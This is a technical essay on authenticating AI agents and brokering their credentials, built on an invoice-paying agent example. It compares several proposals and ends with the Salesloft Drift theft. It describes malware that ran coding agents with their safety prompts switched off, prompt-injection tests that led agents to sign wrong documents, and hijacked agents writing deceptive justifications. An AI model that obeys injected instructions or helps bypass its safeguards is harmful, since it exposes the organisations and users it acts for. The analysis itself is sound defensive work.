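A stolen key does more damage when all customers share one issuer, as they do with Claude Tag. Someone who stole Claude Tag's key could impersonate agents from any organisation that had connected its systems. In the August draft, each customer has its own issuer and servers must keep the issuers' keys apart, so a stolen key might expose only one customer.

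An exact list of permitted agents would help a little, since the attacker would need to know a real agent's ID. Narrow permissions would help more, because even a perfectly forged JWT can't approve payments if the server never grants agents that permission.

After discovering the theft, the payment vendor can stop trusting the issuer, but access tokens it has already issued may keep working until they expire. For Claude Tag, Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* says that exchanged AWS credentials last one hour. Anthropic also suggests that a company can put its own identity provider between the platform and the services, so that it can withdraw trust in one place. However, that provider would pass on forgeries as genuine unless it detected them itself.

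### A wrong trust rule

Suppose the company connects its own authorization server to Claude Tag. The administrator sets the server to check each token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, but forgets to make it check the subject. Every Claude Tag customer has the same issuer, so the server will accept tokens for other customers' agents, even if no token has been stolen.

The audience check probably wouldn't stop a determined outsider, who could enter the company's server address in their own Claude settings. The console makes administrators tick a box confirming that the server checks subjects, but an attacker can tick it too.

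Carleton's separate issuers would have prevented this mistake, because the company's server would trust only the company's own issuer. The August version rejects a shared issuer because it would "move tenancy enforcement into claim evaluation at every Authorization Server". Keeping customers apart would then depend on every server making that check.

Anthropic's *Connect a Google Cloud identity* describes the same risk on Google's cloud, where the condition that checks the subject is optional. Without that condition, other customers' agents can authenticate to the company's identity pool. Those agents still need permissions to do anything, so Anthropic tells administrators never to grant permissions to the pool as a whole.

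Anthropic offers some checks but does not review customers' rules. According to Anthropic, the console can send a gateway a token from outside the organisation to confirm that the gateway rejects it. It can also examine an AWS trust policy that the administrator pastes in, but it has no test for authorization servers. When customers connect to the Claude API, Anthropic evaluates the federation rule itself and requires at least one condition on the subject or other claims, though an administrator can still write a condition that is too broad.

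### Agents that share an identity

Some platforms issue the same identity to several agents. *Workload identity (OIDC)* (Arderne, 2026) describes the tokens issued by Trigger.dev, a platform for running background tasks. The tokens expire after five minutes, and their subject identifies the organisation, project and environment. If the company ran the invoice agent and a newsletter agent in the same production environment, both agents' tokens would have the same subject.

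Trigger.dev's tokens also work with AWS. If a role's trust policy recognised the invoice agent by that subject, an attacker who hijacked the newsletter agent could use the role to read invoices. The company could prevent this by putting the agents in separate projects and trusting only the invoice project's subject.

Claude Tag has a similar limit within a channel, where everyone's requests go out under one agent's identity. The token contains nothing about the person who asked. If the agent proposes a fraudulent payment, an investigator can use the payment system's log to trace it to the channel, but would have to search the Slack messages to find out who requested it.

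## Agents on personal computers: the Agent Authenticator proposal

Suppose the clerk installs the invoice agent on a laptop instead. No hosting company can sign a statement about it, and it runs under the clerk's account, like the browser and anything else the clerk has downloaded. The clerk's company could install a small token service on the laptop to issue short-lived tokens, but the service would have to decide which of these programs should get them.

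Neither the account name nor a secret in a file is enough, because malware that the clerk opens by mistake runs under the same account and can usually read the same files. Encrypting the file may not help, because, as Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) explains, Windows's built-in encryption protects data from other users of the computer but not from malicious programs running as the logged-in user.

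Checking the calling program's code signature, which shows who published it, is more useful. *Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) describes how the password manager 1Password does this for Anthropic's Claude. 1Password checks the connecting program's signature, and the user then approves each request. The paper also proposes a fuller design, in which the trusted app would sign a token for the agent to use as an actor token, valid for at most ten minutes, but 1Password has not built that part yet.

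But a code signature doesn't show who started the program. The Nx malware that began the UNC6426 intrusion ran Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's command-line agent with their safety prompts switched off, according to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package*. These were genuine programs, so a signature check alone would have accepted them. The malicious packages were available for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack. Ganesan cites a count of 2,349 credentials stolen from 1,079 developers' machines.

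### Recognising the agent by who started it

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design for this situation published in November 2026, is a background program that runs outside the agent's account or sandbox. It holds the agent's private keys in the laptop's security chip, which is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on most Windows computers and the Secure Enclave on Macs. It signs only for processes it launched, which it identifies by their lineage (the record of which process started which). Where the operating system allows, it also checks code signatures.

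Suppose the authenticator starts the runtime, the software that launches the agent and makes its network connections. The laptop might then be running these processes:

```
authenticator
└─ agent runtime
   └─ invoice agent
      └─ script that the agent runs

clerk's desktop
└─ malicious program
   └─ second copy of the invoice agent
```

The authenticator would not sign for the second copy of the invoice agent, even though its code is genuine, because a malicious program started it. This check was missing in the Nx case. The authenticator would also need to verify that the clerk, not the malicious program, had asked it to start an agent.

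The script in the upper group is harder to deal with because Ganesan's definition of the agent includes everything the agent starts. If a coding agent installs a malicious package, the package's installation script descends from the agent and passes the lineage check. A code signature check might catch the script. Otherwise, the only protection is the limit on what the agent itself may do.

### Limits on each task

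The design calls this limit a mandate. The clerk signs it with a passkey, a key pair that a phone or computer keeps for signing in to one service. Ganesan lists what a mandate contains, and one for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
agent key:         <hash of the agent's public key>
authenticator:     the one on the clerk's laptop, AL2 or higher
services:          invoice storage, payment system
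actions:           read invoices, propose payments
needs approval:    payments to a new bank account
may delegate:      no
expires:           18:00 today
```

AL2 is an assurance level, explained below. If the agent wants to propose a payment to a new bank account, the process works as follows:

1. The runtime connects to the payment system and reads the service's address from the secure connection. The language model can't supply this address.
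2. The payment system sends a challenge, which is a value it will accept only once.
3. The authenticator checks the process's lineage and the mandate. Because the bank account is new, it sends a summary of the payment to the clerk's phone, and the clerk approves it with the passkey.
4. The authenticator signs the challenge together with the address, the action, a hash of the mandate, the assurance level and a counter. It attaches the clerk's approval, which covers only this action.
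5. The payment system verifies all this and issues a short-lived access token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

The agent has a different key for each service. If a prompt injection sends it to a copy of the payment system's website, the authenticator has no key for that address, so it can't sign. The counter helps detect a copied key, because the service will eventually receive a number that hasn't increased.

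### Hardware-held keys in practice

Chrome's Device Bound Session Credentials already keep a private key in the TPM on ordinary PCs. A website renews the browser's short-lived login cookies only if Chrome proves that it holds the key. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the feature for Windows users in April and reports a "significant reduction in session theft", but gives no figure. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) says that Workspace users of Chrome on Windows now have it by default.

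The feature makes stolen cookies useless on another computer once they expire, so an attacker then has to work on the victim's machine, where security software is more likely to detect the attack. Like DPoP, it doesn't stop malware on the clerk's own laptop from using the key, a limit that W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), acknowledges. Ganesan's lineage check is meant to close this gap, but it runs in software, and the chip can't confirm it.

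The draft standard also warns that malware present when a session begins can register a key of its own. The Agent Authenticator should protect better against this, because the service receives evidence that the key is in secure hardware, as well as a mandate signed by the clerk. However, services could use the hardware evidence to track a laptop from one service to another. Ganesan suggests sending them only the assurance level, which would partly prevent this tracking.

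Ganesan's design has a practical problem on Macs. It relies on App Attest, Apple's system for proving that an app is genuine and holds a key in the Secure Enclave. Apple extended App Attest to Macs with macOS 27 (*Secure your apps with App Attest*, 2026). But the authenticator is a background program, and an Apple engineer said that App Attest on Macs works only in full apps (*DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27*). An Apple engineer's answer in *AppAttest for MacOS27* adds that the key belongs to the main app, which probably can't share it even with its own extensions. Both answers date from the testing period, so Apple may have changed this since. If not, the authenticator could be an ordinary app running under the clerk's account, with the agent confined to a sandbox.

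### The four assurance levels

The authenticator converts evidence from different chips and platforms into one of four assurance levels, so that a relying service doesn't have to understand every manufacturer's format:

| Level | What protects the key | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software only | The invoice agent's private key is in a file on the laptop |
| AL1 | The operating system's keystore without hardware isolation, or only a cloud workload identity | An old laptop without a security chip keeps the key in its system keystore |
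| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, with the computer's other software not isolated | The key is in the laptop's TPM |
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code, after a check of the runtime | The agent runs in a protected virtual machine on a cloud server |

A service can then write a simple rule. Ganesan's example is that publishing a software package requires AL2 and human approval.

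The levels mainly rank how hard the key is to copy, not how reliably the program using it is identified. At AL2, the TPM protects the key, but the lineage check still distinguishes the agent from malware. An agent on a cloud server might get only AL1, even if SPIRE had checked its program file before giving it an identity. A company more worried about impostors on the same machine than about copied keys might reasonably prefer the cloud agent, so the levels aren't a general ranking of trust.

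### Services that accept only ordinary tokens

Most services support none of this today. Ganesan's design can use existing protocols, including OAuth token exchange, but a payment system from 2009 may not support those either. In that case, the authenticator can obtain an ordinary token through a credential broker. The authenticator never shows the token to the model, and it records the action at AL1 or lower, even if the laptop has a TPM.

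The lower level is appropriate because the old payment system can't check the agent's key or the mandate, however good the evidence about the agent is. The payment system probably never receives the level, only the token, so the level is more useful to an auditor. If somebody steals tokens from the broker, the auditor can start with the actions recorded at AL1 or below, and treat the authenticator's record of those actions as incomplete, because a thief using a stolen token would bypass the authenticator. A newer service that receives the level can refuse any request below AL2. The mandate also sets a minimum level, so if the authenticator applied that minimum to these requests, the clerk could rule out the fallback for payments.

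However, AL1 is not the lowest level, and it also covers cloud workload identities and keys in a system keystore, so an auditor who sees only "AL1" can't tell whether the agent used an ordinary token. A separate field recording whether it did would be more useful than the cap.

### What Ganesan has tested

Ganesan has not built a full version of the authenticator and reports no measurements of its speed, usability or security. The security analysis is an informal argument, and there is no formal proof yet.

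The closest thing to an evaluation is Ganesan's judgement that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents, including the Nx attack, and contained the other two. These judgements are plausible but optimistic. Ganesan counts the Nx attack as blocked because the malware would have found no credentials on disk. That assumes every service the developer used had adopted the design, or at least that no old token was left in a configuration file.

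### An attacker with administrator rights

Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator rights from the threat model and concedes that they can defeat the lineage check. Such an attacker could make malware look like a process that the authenticator launched, and so get the malware's requests signed.

The authenticator keeps a signed log in which each entry depends on the one before it, and services receive the log's latest hash with every request. An administrator who stopped the authenticator would therefore leave a visible gap, but the log would look normal if an attacker kept the authenticator running and fed it false requests.

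Chrome's experience suggests that even attackers without these rights may get past a local check. In 2024, Google added a privileged service on Windows that decrypts Chrome's cookies only for Chrome. Google expected that malware would then need either system privileges or a way to inject code into the browser. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection* reports that malware developers have repeatedly found ways around the check. Google noted that the protection works best where companies don't let staff run downloaded files as an administrator. The same would be true of the Agent Authenticator, but its main intended users are developers, who often have administrator rights on their own laptops.

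### A hijacked agent that the authenticator launched

An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice still has the right lineage, signature and key. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested this problem in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, using a separate system built at Huawei. Their agents signed documents using a keystore, a device that makes signatures without releasing the private key. The researchers planted instructions in the material the agents read and tested three models that tend to follow such instructions.

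The attacker tried 108 times to make the agent sign the wrong document. With the keystore in place but the other checks off, 18 attempts succeeded. The attacker also tried 36 times to steal the key. Eight attempts succeeded when the key was in an ordinary file, and none did when it was in the keystore. So the keystore prevented theft of the key but not its misuse. With all the system's checks on, none of the 144 attacks worked.

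The researchers ran these attacks on a software imitation of a keystore, though the system also passed its functional tests on a real TPM. Signing on the TPM took about 350 milliseconds, which is fast enough for approving documents but slow for an agent that makes hundreds of requests a minute.

The operator recorded a hash of the document to be signed before the agent read anything, and the system stopped the wrong signatures by refusing to sign any other document. Sambrook and Sovio suggest doing the same for payments, by fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. This would not work well for the invoice agent, which has to find the amount in the invoice. The company could still fix each supplier's bank account in advance, which would stop the most profitable fraud.

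If the operator can't specify in advance what the agent should sign, the system asks a person to approve the request. In tests on two models, the attacks' success rate fell to zero, from 87% on one model and 100% on the other. But no person reviewed these requests. They expired unanswered, which the system treats as a refusal. In the tests with legitimate requests, the software approved them automatically. The experiment therefore shows that the system waits for an answer, but it doesn't test whether people would answer correctly.

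### Approval by habit

Ganesan also relies on people to approve the most dangerous actions, and argues that malware can't forge a clerk's approval. This protection fails if the clerk approves every request, because malware can then get approval without forging it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many users come close to this. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

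Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a clerk handling the company's money. Even so, a safeguard that fails more than four times in five is a weak last defence, and the decline over a session suggests that asking more often weakens it.

Ganesan acknowledges the problem and wants user studies. The design limits approvals to actions listed in the mandate and shows the clerk exactly what the authenticator will sign. This helps only if the clerk can recognise a bad request, and an accurate summary of a €4,200 payment to a new account doesn't show that the account belongs to a thief.

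The mandate itself may get more attention than individual requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read some of what they are asked to approve. A clerk who signs one mandate each morning might notice an unfamiliar service in it, but would be less likely to notice one in the fortieth request of the day.

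## Credential Broker for Agents: refusing to issue without attestation

When a service accepts only ordinary tokens, Ganesan's authenticator still gets one and records that the evidence was weaker. The Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A), by Hartman of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, is stricter. It issues credentials only to agents that SPIRE has attested, and it stops issuing credentials when one of its main components fails.

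Hartman's motivating example is the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a program that holds a company's keys to many AI providers. The draft, which dates from the same month, describes a design and reports no implementation or tests. By late August, Hartman had not published a second version, and no IETF working group had adopted the first, which was due to expire on September 30.

### From request to token

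Suppose the company puts this broker in front of its storage service and payment system, and the clerk asks the invoice agent to process the morning's bills. SPIRE attests the agent and gives it an SVID for this session alone, with a name such as `spiffe://example.org/agent/clerk/17`. The agent then fills in a form that Hartman calls a task request envelope:

```
{
  "envelope_version": "1.0",
  "agent_svid": "<the invoice agent's SVID>",
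  "request_id": "<unique ID>",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:00:00Z",
  "target": {
    "service": "invoice-storage",
    "action": "read",
    "resource": "invoices/",
    "scope": ["invoices:read"]
  },
  "justification": {
    "task_id": "morning-bills",
    "description": "Read this morning's invoices"
  },
  "ttl_seconds": 60,
  "signature": "<the agent's signature>"
}
```

One component of the broker makes policy decisions and never sees a credential. Another delivers credentials and never makes policy decisions. The request passes through both:

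1. The agent sends the envelope to the policy component over mutual TLS.
2. The policy component verifies the SVID, checks whether its rules let this agent read this folder, and compares the request with the agent's past behaviour.
3. It approves a routine, low-risk request at once. It sends an unusual one to a person, usually the agent's owner, and treats silence as a refusal after five minutes by default. For destructive or administrative requests, the approver must also use a security key or passkey.
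4. The policy component signs a decision that states the exact permissions and lifetime, which may be narrower than the agent requested, and sends it to the delivery component.
5. The delivery component fetches the storage service's long-lived credential from a vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token, and erases its own copy of the credential.
6. The agent uses the token at the storage service. When the token expires, the agent has to make a new request, because the broker doesn't renew tokens.

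The broker records all this in a log that neither component can edit.

The split limits what an attacker gains from breaking into one component. An attacker who takes over the policy component can approve any request but can't read the long-lived credentials. They would also need an agent to collect the tokens, though one hijacked invoice agent would be enough.

The `description` field is meant only for investigators. Hartman forbids the policy component from using it, because a hijacked agent could write whatever seemed most likely to win approval. Some risk remains even if developers follow this rule, contrary to the draft's conclusion, because a person who approves an unusual request also sees the description. Instructions hidden in an invoice could make the agent write "Supplier has changed banks, confirmed by phone", and a clerk reviewing the request might believe it.

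### What the agent holds

Hartman describes three ways of giving an agent access:

| Model | What the agent holds | What a thief can do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy the call | A session token that works only at the broker | Call the service through the broker until the session token expires |
| Mint a token | A short-lived token for the service | Call the service directly until the token expires |
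| Hand over the key | The service's long-lived key | Use everything the key permits until the broker revokes it |

With a proxy, the agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the real credential and forwards the request. This works even for the payment system from 2009, which can't issue short-lived tokens, and the broker can inspect each payment. But the proxy has to handle the format of every service behind it. It also adds a network hop to every call, and if it fails, all those calls fail.

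Hartman recommends minting credentials wherever the service supports it, for example through AWS's AssumeRole or OAuth token exchange. The service then sets the minimum lifetime. Hartman's sample envelope specifies a 60-second lifetime, but an AssumeRole session lasts at least 15 minutes. On AWS, the broker would have to end the session early or accept the longer lifetime.

The broker gives an agent the key itself only as a last resort, for old services, and flags each handover in its log. It immediately schedules the key's revocation. If the revocation fails, the agent keeps a working key indefinitely. Revoking a key also cuts off any other program that shares it, so the broker would need a separate key for each task.

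The draft also requires DPoP, which ties a token to the agent's private key. If a service doesn't support DPoP, the broker's proxy checks the agent's proof instead. Taken literally, this would send every call to such a service through the proxy, probably including calls to AWS, which uses its own request signing. Minting could then hardly be the main model. The smallest version of the design leaves out both DPoP and the proxy, so it issues ordinary bearer tokens.

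Hartman's network rules have a similar problem. A hijacked agent might find an old API key in a configuration file and use it to bypass the broker, so Hartman suggests blocking direct traffic from agents to the services behind the broker. But this would also block agents with minted tokens, which are supposed to call those services directly. The draft's other suggestion of putting a small proxy beside each agent fits better, because the proxy forwards only calls with a token from the broker.

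### Risks that Hartman accepts

The draft lists eleven threats and rates only one, a compromise of the delivery component, at the highest severity. That component has to handle long-lived credentials, so Hartman removes its command shell, restricts its network access and makes it erase each credential immediately after use. An attacker inside it can still copy credentials as they pass through, a risk Hartman calls "irreducible" for minted tokens. The attacker would have to wait for agents to request each service, but could probably copy most of the credentials in regular use within a week. The proxy model is no safer here, because the broker uses the real credential on every call.

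Revocation can also be slow because services often cache access decisions instead of checking each time. If an administrator revokes the invoice agent's token at 10:05 and the storage service caches decisions for five minutes, the token may work until 10:10. Hartman's main solution is to make tokens so short-lived that they expire first, which works only for services that can issue such tokens.

Agents can also combine narrow permissions. Suppose the invoice agent can propose payments, a second agent can change suppliers' bank accounts in the company's records, and neither can do both. An attacker who hijacks both agents can replace a real supplier's account number and then propose a payment that matches the records. The policy component would approve both requests because each agent stays within its own policy.

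Hartman proposes software that looks for suspicious patterns across agents, but it is part of only the most advanced version of the design and needs a learning period in each new deployment. A fixed rule seems more reliable here. For instance, the payment system could hold any payment to a bank account that someone changed in the past week.

### When a component fails

A broker that fails closed refuses requests when it can't check them. Hartman sets a rule for each component:

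| What is unavailable | What the broker does |
|---|---|
| Policy component | Issues nothing |
| Delivery component | Issues nothing |
| Vault | Issues nothing |
| Audit log | Issues nothing |
| Approval service | Continues automatic approvals and refuses requests that need a person |
| SPIRE | Accepts existing SVIDs until they expire but starts no new sessions |

The first four all have to work before the invoice agent can get a token. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the broker can issue tokens for this share of the time:

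*A* = 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996

That is about 35 hours of downtime a year, compared with about nine for a single component. Hartman says only the proxy model has a single point of failure, because an agent with a minted token can make calls without the broker. But with 60-second tokens, an outage of any of these four components would stop every agent within about a minute. Spare copies of each component would reduce the downtime but add cost.

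A SPIRE outage takes effect more gradually. SVIDs in this design last an hour by default, so if agents' start times were evenly spread, a third of them would lose their identity in the first 20 minutes. An agent the clerk tried to start during the outage would get no identity.

The draft is unclear about what running agents can do in that hour. Its failure rules keep existing SVIDs valid, but another passage requires an agent to attest again whenever a token expires. If that requirement still applies, the invoice agent couldn't use its valid SVID to get another token and would stop after a minute.

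Hartman's naming scheme makes SPIRE outages worse. While the central server was down, the SPIRE agent on a machine could probably still inspect a newly started invoice agent and give it a stored SVID, but only if the name already existed. Hartman gives every session a new name, which makes the log more precise but requires a new SVID from the server each time. A company could instead use one name per agent and record the session in a separate log field, which would preserve some service during an outage without weakening its checks.

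### The emergency override

Hartman allows one exception, called "break-glass", which two people must authorize together. It bypasses the policy component for 30 minutes by default, but its use is still recorded in the audit log and must be reviewed afterwards.

The broker has an override because people under pressure make exceptions anyway. If the broker refuses to issue tokens on the last working day of the month, when the company has to pay its suppliers, somebody may put an API key in the invoice agent's configuration file and forget to remove it. An official override at least leaves a record and expires automatically.

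The override replaces only the policy component's decision. The broker still needs the vault and the delivery component to produce a credential, so the override can't help if either is down. Hartman doesn't say whether the two people can approve an agent that has no SVID, so the override may be no use in a SPIRE outage. Hartman also doesn't say in the draft whether a token issued in the 29th minute has to expire when the override does.

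The smallest version of the design also lacks the override, and someone who runs the broker alone at home has no second person to authorize one.

### The argument for refusing

Hartman's only stated reason for refusing to issue credentials during a SPIRE outage is that the identity "cannot be attested". The rest of the design suggests a stronger reason, that almost every other check depends on knowing which agent is asking. The policy component looks up the rules for the name in the SVID and compares the request with that agent's history. If an impostor has the invoice agent's name, the policy component applies the invoice agent's rules, finds the request normal and approves it, and the log records the request as the invoice agent's.

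Fallback issuance would also reward attackers who can cause an outage. An attacker who has stolen the invoice agent's password could overload the SPIRE server, which may be much easier than defeating its checks, and then log in. If the broker refuses everyone during the outage, the same attack only interrupts the accounts department's work.

Refusing to issue credentials without attestation causes downtime. It also permanently excludes any agent that SPIRE can't attest, such as one on a personal computer or a rented platform, which is probably the bigger problem. Hartman nevertheless intends the design for home users, with all the components on one machine, and says that the trust model is the same there as in a large company. That is hard to accept, since anyone with administrator rights on that machine could take over SPIRE, the policy component and the vault together.

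Many companies are also far from ready. Even for human users, most organisations are still between the first two of the four stages in the US government's model for zero trust (checking every request wherever it comes from), according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. This is a practitioner's impression from years of work with federal agencies, not a survey result.

If the broker refuses to issue a token, an employee may give the agent an API key instead, which is worse than a 15-minute token issued on weak evidence. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) makes a similar argument about approving agents. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues that refusing employees' requests for agents leads to "shadow adoption", which the security team can't see.

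A strict rule also doesn't guarantee strong evidence. Hartman requires hardware attestation for large companies, but a smaller company could comply with the draft using join tokens and a registration that checks only the user account.

### CoSAI: controls that depend on risk

Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) takes a more flexible approach. The coalition, known as CoSAI, is an industry project with contributors from Google, IBM, Intel and other companies. Its paper appeared nine days before Hartman's draft and sorts agents by what they can do and how much harm they could cause:

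| Agent | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability, low risk | Answering public questions | A short-lived account with few permissions, registration, basic logs |
| High capability, low risk | Automating low-impact internal work | Short-lived tokens with few permissions, alerts for unusual access |
| Low capability, high risk | Reading sensitive data | Attestation of the environment, credentials for one task at a time |
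| High capability, high risk | Financial operations | Temporary identities, delegation that names the user, continuous checks, human approval |

The paper's own example is an agent that reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders, proposes payments and makes small ones itself. A sample rule lets the agent make a payment of up to 5,000 to an approved supplier if it is acting for an accounts analyst and the payment's risk score is low.

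An agent that only reads invoices still has access to prices and bank details. If the company considers invoices sensitive, the table calls for attestation of the environment even though the agent can't change anything. If the company considers them low-impact, short-lived tokens with few permissions are enough.

Coalition for Secure AI is less consistent about agents that can make payments. One passage says agents whose tasks need higher assurance "must perform runtime attestation". Another says high-risk agents should have at least platform attestation. A third requires high-risk agents to use short-lived credentials "and, where feasible, strong attestation".

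The last version would allow fallback issuance for the agents that can do the most damage. It also lets the company decide whether attestation is feasible. A company could call it infeasible because it has never installed SPIRE, or because its SPIRE server has been down for ten minutes.

Another of the paper's rules narrows this exception. Gateways that check highly capable agents must fail closed, with a safe fallback such as stopping the agent or requiring human approval for its actions. The paper classes its invoice agent as highly capable. So if attestation fails while the agent is paying the morning's bills, it shouldn't keep paying them with only a password, but a clerk could approve each payment until SPIRE recovers.

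For agents from outside the company, the paper similarly recommends checking a signed, short-lived credential on each request and granting few permissions by default, such as read-only access. Agents with weaker evidence therefore get weaker tokens, which is probably the most sensible rule for fallback issuance in general.

### The IETF draft: several kinds of evidence

Kasselman and colleagues also let the required evidence depend on the risk. Their March 2026 draft accepts one kind of attestation when the risk is low and says that higher risks may require several. Its examples of attestation range from a statement signed by secure hardware to an operator's own assertion.

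For an agent that only reads invoices, the operator's assertion might therefore be enough. An administrator could state that the program on a certain server is the invoice agent, and the STS could issue a token on that basis. If the agent can pay invoices, the STS might also require a platform assertion and a hash of the program file. The draft doesn't specify how much risk calls for a second kind of evidence, or which kinds count for more.

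The draft defines attestation so broadly that its position looks closer to Hartman's than it is. Under that definition, a company could truthfully say that its STS never issues a token without attestation even if the STS relied entirely on what the company's own administrator typed into a form, which would still be fallback issuance.

This work has more institutional support than Hartman's. In July, Kasselman and colleagues published a third revision, which presents its advice as best practice. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft, and a working-group document had replaced their version by September.

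### Anthropic's guide: three tiers

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a security guide for companies on May 27. It describes three tiers of controls, which depend on a company's maturity and its tolerance for risk, and calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, lists the identity controls in each tier:

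| Tier, as Pomerium names it | Intended for | Identity controls |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Small deployments | Cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens |
| Enterprise | Most organisations | Certificates, mutual TLS |
| Advanced | Regulated industries and others for whom a breach would be severe | Keys in secure hardware, attestation |

Sprinto's *Anthropic’s Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* uses the same tier names as Pomerium. "Advanced" is the top tier in these two summaries but the middle tier in Anthropic's announcement, which could confuse a company that is told to aim for it.

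According to the guide, most companies can run agents without attestation. An invoice agent, for example, could get short-lived tokens using a private key stored in a file, though a thief could copy that key. The guide does expect today's top tier to eventually become the standard for most organisations.

The tiers mostly classify companies, so they don't directly show whether an agent that pays needs more security than one that reads. But according to Sprinto, the guide also says that spending on security should match an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if compromised. An agent that can only read one folder has a small blast radius, and one that can also pay has a much larger one. By that principle, even a small company might want attestation for an agent that pays, whatever the company's tier.

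The guide is stricter about long-lived keys than about attestation. Pomerium reports that static API keys no longer qualify even for the lowest tier, and Kasselman and colleagues call them "an antipattern for agent identity". The Coalition for Secure AI still permits narrowly scoped API keys for simple, low-risk agents, with frequent replacement and a plan to phase them out.

### Reading invoices and paying them

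If nobody can attest the invoice agent, the four positions lead to different decisions:

| | The agent only reads invoices | The agent can also pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hartman | Refuse | Refuse |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Refuse if the invoices are sensitive; otherwise issue a short-lived token | Stop the agent or have a person approve its payments, though "where feasible" leaves room for an exception |
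| Kasselman and colleagues | An operator's assertion may be enough | Probably require several kinds of evidence |
| Anthropic's guide, according to Pomerium | Issue a short-lived token, unless the company is in the top tier | The same, though the larger blast radius argues for attestation |

A rough calculation shows why the two columns should differ. Let *p* be the chance that an unattested request comes from an impostor, *H* the harm an impostor could do with the token, and *W* the cost of making the real agent wait. Issuing the token is worthwhile only if

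*p* × *H* < *W*

Suppose an hour's delay costs the accounts department €50. If leaked invoices would cost the company €5,000, issuing a token to read them is worth the risk as long as *p* is below 1%. If the agent can make payments of up to €5,000 and a thief could make ten before anyone noticed, *H* is €50,000 and *p* has to be below 0.1%.

*p* is hard to estimate. An attacker who caused the outage will certainly send a request during it, so a company might set *p* too low if it relies on ordinary days, when nearly every request comes from the real agent. This favours Hartman's rule for payments, where a small error in *p* can cause a large loss. For reading invoices, the choice depends on how sensitive they are and what evidence is left. A platform assertion keeps *p* much lower than a password in a file does.

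The company could also decide in advance which permissions remain available during an outage. If its invoices aren't very sensitive, the STS could keep issuing tokens to read them based on a platform assertion, but issue none for payments, which the clerk would make by hand. The clerk should take the bank details from the company's own supplier records, because an impostor could have written any proposal that appears to come from the agent.

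## Two credential thefts: Salesloft Drift and LiteLLM

A broker that keeps keys away from agents has to store them itself. Two large thefts show what can happen to such a store, and to what extent shorter credential lifetimes and narrower permissions would have helped. The first, in August 2025, involved Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift passed these conversations to each company's account at Salesforce, which stores customer records. It used OAuth tokens that Drift's owner, Salesloft, kept in its own cloud.

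### How the attacker reached Drift's tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on March 22, 2025. The attacker used access tokens for Salesloft's GitHub account to look for secrets, and copied code and secrets stored in environment variables. They then got into Drift's AWS account and took customers' OAuth tokens.

Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into either account when CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* appeared. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) suggests the attacker may have used the GitHub account to get into AWS. Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so anyone who controlled that account could probably reach AWS.

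*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) dates the theft of customer data to August 8–18. The attacker exported records from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched them for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. On August 9 they also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

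On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. Salesloft took Drift offline from September 5 to 16. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

The usual figure of 700 victims comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By the time of CyberScoop's article, nearly 40 companies had publicly said they were affected. The number that lost data is probably in the hundreds, but nobody has published a confirmed count.

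### How long the tokens worked and what they allowed

The attacker could probably renew the tokens. The Hacker News reports that the attacker stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens. A refresh token usually works only with the application's client secret. Salesloft doesn't say whether the attacker had Drift's client secret, but it later replaced all the client keys it managed centrally to stop the attacker from getting back in.

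Salesloft, Google and Cloudflare don't give the access tokens' lifetime in their accounts of the theft. However, Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that was among the victims, published a timeline of what the attacker did in its Salesforce account:

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| August 12, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record |
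| August 13, 19:33 | Logged in again and ran a first broad query on support cases |
| August 14, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and studied how staff handle cases |
| August 16, 19:26 | Logged in again and counted the support cases |
| August 17, 11:11 | Logged in from a new address and copied the text of the cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| August 17, 11:15 | Deleted the export job to hide the theft |

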